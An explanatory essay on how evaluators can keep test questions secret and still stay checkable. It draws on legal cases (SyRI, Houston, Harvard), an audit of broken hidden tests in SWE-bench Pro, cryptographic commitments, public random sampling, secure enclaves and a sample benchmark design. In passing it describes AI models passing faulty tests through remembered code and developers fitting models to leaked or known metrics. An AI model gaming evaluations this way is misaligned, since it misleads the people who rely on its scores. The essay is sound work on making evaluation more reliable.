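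The Dutch government would not reveal the warning signs or the model used in SyRI, its system for linking records to detect fraud, because people could then adjust their behavior. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) explains that this defense failed because the judges couldn't check anything the government told them. The government described the model as a simple decision tree that its inspectors had validated, but the judges saw no evidence of the validation. They accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government could link records to fight it, and they didn't find that SyRI discriminated or that the fear of gaming was unfounded.

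The government had used SyRI only in neighborhoods it considered problem areas. The court saw a risk that the system would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background, and couldn't tell whether anyone had dealt with it. It ruled that the law violated the right to private life because the law provided neither insight into the model nor other safeguards to make up for the secrecy. The government didn't appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

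Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked. But the government probably had a good reason to hide some of the warning signs. One example from the parliamentary record is a person who has several lock-up garages and registers many vehicles in a short time. A fraudster who knew this could register the vehicles in other people's names. The results of a validation study would not have helped the fraudster. If they had shown that most of the people SyRI flagged turned out to be committing fraud, and that it was about equally reliable for different groups, the government would have had a much stronger case.

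### Teacher scores in Houston

In Houston, the reason for secrecy was commercial. The school district hired the software company SAS to estimate from test results how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that these estimates made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations from 2011–12 to 2015–16, and that the district could dismiss teachers because of them. According to Courthouse News, the district announced a goal of dismissing 85% of the teachers it rated as ineffective.

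SAS treated its method as a trade secret. According to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research site, the district didn't check the scores itself and conceded that teachers couldn't reproduce their own. So a teacher who lost a job because of a typing error or a software fault had no way to find out.

In May 2017, the judge in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (Smith, 2017) let the teachers pursue their claim that this denied them a fair procedure. He did not order SAS to publish its method, but wrote that when a public agency bases such decisions on secret algorithms, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy" (quoted in Ravitch, 2017, *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*). On this reasoning, a company may keep its method secret, but a public employer may not use that secret method to dismiss people. The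 two sides settled that October.

The ruling left open whether the scores were any good. The district could have tested this without seeing the software's code, for example by randomly splitting each teacher's pupils into two halves and asking SAS to score each half separately. If many teachers had been rated effective with one half and ineffective with the other, the scores would have been too unreliable to justify dismissing anyone.

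### Harvard's personal rating

Harvard's admissions officers rated each applicant's academic work, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities. Then a committee, which used no secret formula, discussed the applicants and voted. Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard in 2014, arguing that this holistic process discriminated against Asian Americans. Harvard tried to keep many details of the process out of the public record, partly on the grounds that applicants and paid consultants would tailor applications to whatever they thought the university wanted.

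Admissions data released in the case showed that, on average, Asian American applicants had higher academic ratings than white applicants but lower personal ratings. Each side hired an economist to explain this. Peter Arcidiacono, for the plaintiffs, left the personal rating out of his main analysis because he believed it was biased, and found that Asian Americans were less likely to get in than similar white applicants. David Card, for Harvard, included the rating and found no significant difference.

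Harvard argued that grades and test scores leave out much of what matters, and that the personal rating drew on essays, interviews and letters from teachers. If teachers wrote less warmly about Asian American pupils, those pupils could get lower ratings even if Harvard's staff were impartial. The trial judge found no intentional discrimination and ruled for Harvard in 2019, and an appeals court agreed. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard because it took race into account. The majority also objected that judges had no way to measure whether Harvard was achieving aims such as training future leaders.

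The error-rate test couldn't settle this dispute because nobody had an independent record of which applicants deserved a high personal rating. Double scoring would have come closer, and its results wouldn't have helped consultants improve applicants' essays. Harvard could have removed names and other signs of ethnicity from a sample of old applications and had different officers rate them again. If the gap had shrunk, the officers' knowledge of applicants' ethnicity would have been a likely cause. If it had stayed the same, the cause would more probably have been something in the applications themselves, including the teachers' letters.

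### A test that turned on one space

The hidden criteria in an AI benchmark may be wrong because nobody has checked them carefully. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro and the hidden tests that grade them.

An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers' review found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all 731 tasks are broken. There may be more among the other 445, which neither review covered.

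Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, and some descriptions left out whole requirements or misled the model. Other tests checked so little that an unfinished solution could pass.

One task asks for code that writes out the entries in a table of contents. The description specifies the exact spacing and gives an example, but the hidden test expects something else. In this comparison, ␣ stands for a space at the start of the line:

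```
Description:    ␣| Chapter 1 | 1
Hidden test:   ␣␣| Chapter 1 | 1
```

A model that follows the description fails this task, because passing requires a second space that the description gives it no reason to add. A model might add the space by luck, or because it remembers the project's published code, so the task favors contaminated models over careful ones.

The best pass rate on the public tasks shows that this wasn't the only such case. A rate of 80.3% means 587 passes, but the agents' review left only 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 passes were on broken ones. Tests that checked too little were the main fault in about 30 tasks, so at least 26 passes were on tasks with a different main fault, such as a hidden demand or a misleading description. The same calculation with the engineers' figures gives at least 36. The models may have guessed or remembered what those tests required, and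 the scores don't distinguish between the two.

OpenAI could find these faults because the tests are hidden only from the model during its attempt. When a benchmark's owner hides the tests from everyone, outsiders can still check whether honest work passes. They can have some engineers solve a sample of the tasks from the descriptions alone, and have others review the solutions. The owner then runs the hidden tests and reports only which solutions passed. If solutions that the reviewers approved keep failing, the tests are probably faulty.

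## Publishing the procedure while hiding the questions

In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The best known is that a cipher system must stay safe even if the enemy steals it. Only a short key should have to stay secret, and the cipher's users should be able to change it easily. An army that loses a cipher machine can then change its keys instead of replacing its machines, as it would have to if the design were the secret.

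More generally, Petitcolas (2023) argues in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that because any secret can leak, a system should have as few secrets as possible, and they should be easy to replace.

The questions in an evaluation work like a cryptographic key, as do the dates of inspections and the seed, the number from which a computer generates a random draw. The evaluator can publish the syllabus, the scoring rules and the method of choosing questions, and can write new questions if this year's leak. In *M-GATE*, a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) explain how linguists wrote and selected the sentences and release a few examples that aren't in use, but they keep the real test sentences private.

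A good question may take an expert hours to write, though, while a computer can generate a new key instantly. A question also loses some of its value every time someone sees it, whereas an army can use one key for many messages.

### Where the comparison with ciphers fails

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what AI developers could learn from computer security, where people have argued about secrecy for decades. They accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. But relying on this is dangerous, because attackers may work out the design anyway, while friendly outsiders can't find and report its flaws.

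Hall and colleagues also identify a problem that, as far as they know, has no good equivalent in security research. Because of Goodhart's law, publishing a metric can make the system less useful. They don't resolve this conflict, but they still see benefits in publishing metrics, because nobody can fully analyze a system without knowing what it optimizes.

The conflict arises because a weak measure, unlike a good cipher, becomes less reliable when people know how it works. Suppose a program grades research reports partly by counting the sources they cite. A developer who learns this can train its model to cite more sources. Writing new questions won't help, because the weakness is in the grading. Hiding the formula won't stop a training process from finding that weakness.

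An evaluator can apply Kerckhoffs's principle to its own measure by asking whether the scores would still mean anything if everyone knew the scoring rules. If they wouldn't, keeping the rules secret may be a reasonable stopgap while the evaluator looks for a better measure.

### Sealing the test in advance

A company that scores badly on a secret rubric may suspect that the evaluator rewrote the rubric after seeing the answers. The evaluator can rule this out with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines a commitment by two properties: what the evaluator publishes reveals nothing about the contents, and the evaluator can't later reveal different contents.

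The usual tool is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, while changing one comma gives a completely different one. There is no publicly known practical way to make two files with the same string. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. It puts the questions, rubric and grading instructions in a file and adds a long random number, called a salt.
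2. It publishes the hash of the file before testing begins.
3. It runs the tests.
4. When the material no longer has to be secret, it releases the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

The salt matters when the contents are easy to guess. Suppose the only secret is the weight on accuracy, a whole number from 0 to 100. Without the salt, someone could hash all 101 possible files and see which one matched.

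*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, ties each private test to fixed versions of the data, code, prompts and AI judge. Otherwise an evaluator could change the result without changing the questions, for example by switching to a judge that favors a particular company's model.

Sealing the criteria in advance addresses Manheim's worry that an evaluator will choose them to fit a decision it has already made. It doesn't show that the questions are good or that the evaluator has kept them secret. A dishonest evaluator could also seal ten rubrics and open only the one that gives the result it wants, so it should announce beforehand how many it will seal. An expert's unwritten judgment can't be sealed, but the expert's scores can be, before anyone reveals whose work they belong to.

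### Drawing a sample in public

An evaluator that can't release all its questions can release a random sample so that outsiders can judge their quality. But it might pick its best questions and call them random. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a way to prevent this:

1. The evaluator makes a salted hash of every question, signs the list of hashes and registers it with several independent servers.
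2. A few seconds later, a public "randomness beacon" produces a new random number. Many computers run the beacon jointly, and nobody can predict or choose the number unless a large enough group of them colludes.
3. A published formula uses this number to pick a sample from the list.
4. The evaluator releases the sampled questions and their salts. Anyone can check that the formula picked these questions and that each one matches its hash. A question that the evaluator doesn't release counts as faulty.

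Similarly, some election auditors finalize a list of the ballots before a public random draw, then check the ballots drawn.

The table shows how likely a sample of 100 questions out of 1,000 is to miss every faulty one.

| Faulty questions | One draw | Best of five secret draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 88% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 2.2% |

A sample is likely to reveal common faults but miss rare ones. In the last column, a dishonest evaluator registers five versions of its list, perhaps with the questions in a different order, and shows only the draw it likes best. To prevent this, everyone agrees in advance on a name for the audit and on which servers must confirm it. An honest server accepts only one list under each name, so one honest server among them is enough to stop the evaluator from choosing between draws.

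The draw shows that the sample fairly represents the registered list, but not that the evaluator used that list to test anyone. To check that, an auditor would have to compare the hashes with the test records. The sample also uses up a tenth of the questions. Karamuk and colleagues have tried the method only on their own computers so far and plan to use it in a benchmark for video models.

### Releasing questions after use

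New York passed a "truth-in-testing" law for admissions tests in 1979 after lobbying by consumer and civil rights groups. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents*, normally requires a testing organization to file the questions, the answers and the scoring rules with the state within 30 days of releasing the results. These become public records. Test takers can also get a copy of their own answers and the correct ones.

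The law lets testing organizations reuse some test forms. Each year an organization can hold back the forms it gives to up to 5% of its test takers or 5,000 people, whichever is fewer, but it has to file them within three years. If fewer than 2,000 people in New York take a test each year, the organization has to file only one form of that test every three years.

The Association of American Medical Colleges challenged the law in 1980, arguing that disclosure would prevent it from reusing questions and force it to develop expensive new tests. Education Week (1991) reports that the association had never had to comply, because a court had blocked the law in its case, while the organizations behind the SAT and ACT had adopted disclosure nationwide. The law now requires the association to file only one form of its admission test every four years.

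Disclosure also limited students' testing options. According to Education Week (1990), the College Board, which runs the SAT, said confidential tests would let it offer New Yorkers more test dates. It had also stopped giving some specialized tests in the state, including one for Spanish-speaking students, because disclosing them cost too much. Disclosure is hardest on small tests because they bring in fewer fees to pay for new questions.

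The benefit is that many more people look for mistakes. In October 1980 about 830,000 students took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, which included a geometry question about pyramids. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, found a correct answer that the official key marked wrong. The test's administrators changed almost 250,000 scores, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer*. *Pyramid Power* (Wainer, 1981) found that even a detailed statistical analysis of the students' answers would not have revealed the mistake. Statistics can flag a question that strong students miss more often than weak ones, but not one where the strong students make the same mistake as the examiners.

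*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an event in which companies must freeze their AI models before the organizers test them all in the same way. The organizers would keep the tasks sealed until the event is over, and would then have to release everything. The proposal combines these rules because each one alone leaves a loophole. For example, sealed tasks don't stop a company from choosing the test settings that suit its model best.

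Releasing everything suits a single event, but an evaluator that wants to compare models over several years has to keep some questions back.

### Testing a secret model on secret questions

Companies rarely hand over their best models, so an evaluator usually has to send its questions to the company's computers and trust the company not to keep them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) instead tried running a test in a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running, so both sides can check what will happen to their data before they send any.

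In the trial, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before. AVERI, an institute that audits AI systems, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. The setup was meant to hide the prompts from Google and the model from AVERI.

This protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip's maker not working together to break it. In this trial Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that checked the signed hash. AVERI also couldn't inspect all of Google's software, which it knew and accepted. The trial is good evidence that an evaluator can run a private test this way, but weaker evidence that the test would stay private if a company with this much control wanted to cheat.

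Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%. They found that the legal agreements and the review of each other's code were bigger obstacles. The largest models would also need many linked machines, a setup the team hasn't yet tried.

An enclave can prevent a company from keeping the questions, but not from testing many versions of a model and picking the luckiest.

### Who gets to see what

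Cofone and Strandburg point out that disclosure doesn't have to mean telling everyone everything. They distinguish three audiences that want information for different reasons: the people an algorithm judges, the general public and commercial competitors. An AI evaluator could also share some material only with an auditor who must keep it confidential. The table shows one sensible way to divide the material.

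| Material | Tested company | Auditor | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test procedure, scoring rules and error rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hashes and records of random draws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questions still in use | Only during the test, or never if an enclave hides them | Yes | No |
| Results on individual questions | After the questions retire | Yes | After the questions retire |
| Who has seen the questions, and who paid for them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

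Some evaluators also keep parts of their procedure secret. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, said it kept details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". It planned to publish only some of its results and to restrict sensitive, proprietary and national security information. It also said its tests were not comprehensive and did not certify a model as safe.

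This is a good reason to hide the prompts, because a company could train its model on them. It is a weaker reason to hide how many times the institute runs each test or how often its graders agree, since a company could do little with that information. The institute has since released Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, so it no longer keeps all of its methods secret.

Companies also hide a lot from evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only ask the model questions and read its answers, and they get minimal information about how the company built it. At the middle level, they can see some of the model's internal activity and get substantial information about how it was built. At the highest, they can examine the whole model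 and train it further. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

Apollo Research and the UK institute also had little time to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, less than a week each. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) explain in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported study, that companies restrict access partly because evaluators could leak or steal valuable information. But an evaluator who knows nothing about a model's training data may be unable to tell whether the data included the evaluator's questions.

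When the company hides the model and the evaluator hides the test, outsiders can't check the model or the test. Al-Lawati and colleagues object that relying on a trusted third party for private tests makes independent verification harder. Adding an auditor only partly solves this problem, because the public then has to trust the auditor. Releasing the questions later is a better solution. People still have to trust the evaluator until then, but they know when they can check its work.

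### A program with 2,000 questions

Suppose an evaluator wants to test how well AI models from ten companies find mistakes in financial reports. Experts write 2,000 questions with rubrics. The evaluator publishes hashes of the questions and rubrics, then uses a public random number to split the questions into three parts, so that only chance can make one part harder than another.

- **Public (400 questions).** Anyone can read these, along with their answers and rubrics.
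- **Limited-use (1,000 questions).** Each company can submit up to six versions of its model a year. An AI model grades the answers, and the company sees only a total score, rounded to the nearest two percentage points.
- **Single-use (600 questions).** The evaluator uses 300 in March and 300 in September for the official results. All ten companies enter one model each, on the same day. Human experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

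After each official round, the evaluator picks 50 of the 300 questions in a public draw and publishes them 30 days after the results. The following January, the remaining 250 from each of the year's two rounds move to the limited-use part, replacing the 500 questions that have been there for two years. The evaluator publishes the old questions with their answers and rubrics, so every single-use question becomes public within three years of its first use. Experts write 600 new questions for the next year's official rounds.

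| Choice | What it guards against | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 public questions | Companies misunderstanding the task | Scores on these questions soon mean little |
| Six rounded scores a year | Companies fitting their models to the test | Developers get less feedback |
| New questions for official results | Contamination and the effects of earlier scores | Less precise results |
| 600 new questions a year | Leaks building up over time | 1,800 hours of work, if each question takes three |
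| A tenth of the official answers graded twice | Careless or inconsistent grading | 75 extra hours per round |
| Publication within three years | Faults and favoritism that nobody outside can see | Later models can train on the questions |

The cap on submissions reduces the problem of lucky scores but doesn't remove it. If a company submits six equally good versions that would each get 70% of all possible questions right, its top score will be about 1.8 points too high on average. Six rounded scores can also reveal up to 34 bits, but a worst-case guarantee for a test this size allows only two. The evaluator therefore bases no official result on these scores.

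Official scores don't have this problem, but each is based on only 300 questions, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 5.2 points. Using all 600 questions in one yearly round would reduce this to 3.7 points, but companies would wait a year between official results. Two rounds a year seem better while models are improving quickly.

The evaluator can also look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on the limited-use and official questions. The AI grader has to mark both sets, since people may grade more strictly. A gap of more than about six points probably isn't due to chance. The evaluator also runs the same older model in every round to check that the new questions aren't harder.

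If ten models each answer 300 questions, experts have 3,000 answers to grade per round, which takes 750 hours at 15 minutes each. A second expert grades 300 of these answers without seeing the first grade. The evaluator picks the 300 at random after the first experts have finished, so they can't know which answers to grade with extra care. If the two grades match 90% of the time, the margin of error is about 3.4 points. But the sample has only about 30 answers from each model, too few to show whether graders treat one company's model unfairly. If the evaluator suspected that, it would need to have more answers graded twice.

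If 30 of the 300 questions in an official round are faulty, the 50 that the evaluator publishes will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only three are faulty, the chance is 42%, and any faulty questions left unpublished may go unnoticed until they are retired. The evaluator should then correct the old scores, as the PSAT's administrators did.

None of this stops an evaluator from secretly giving the official questions to a company it favors. The hashes would still match and the draws would still be fair. One check is to have outside experts write 100 extra questions after the companies freeze their models, and see whether any model does unusually badly on them compared with the others. With so few questions, though, the favored company's advantage would have to be more than about 10 points to stand out from luck.
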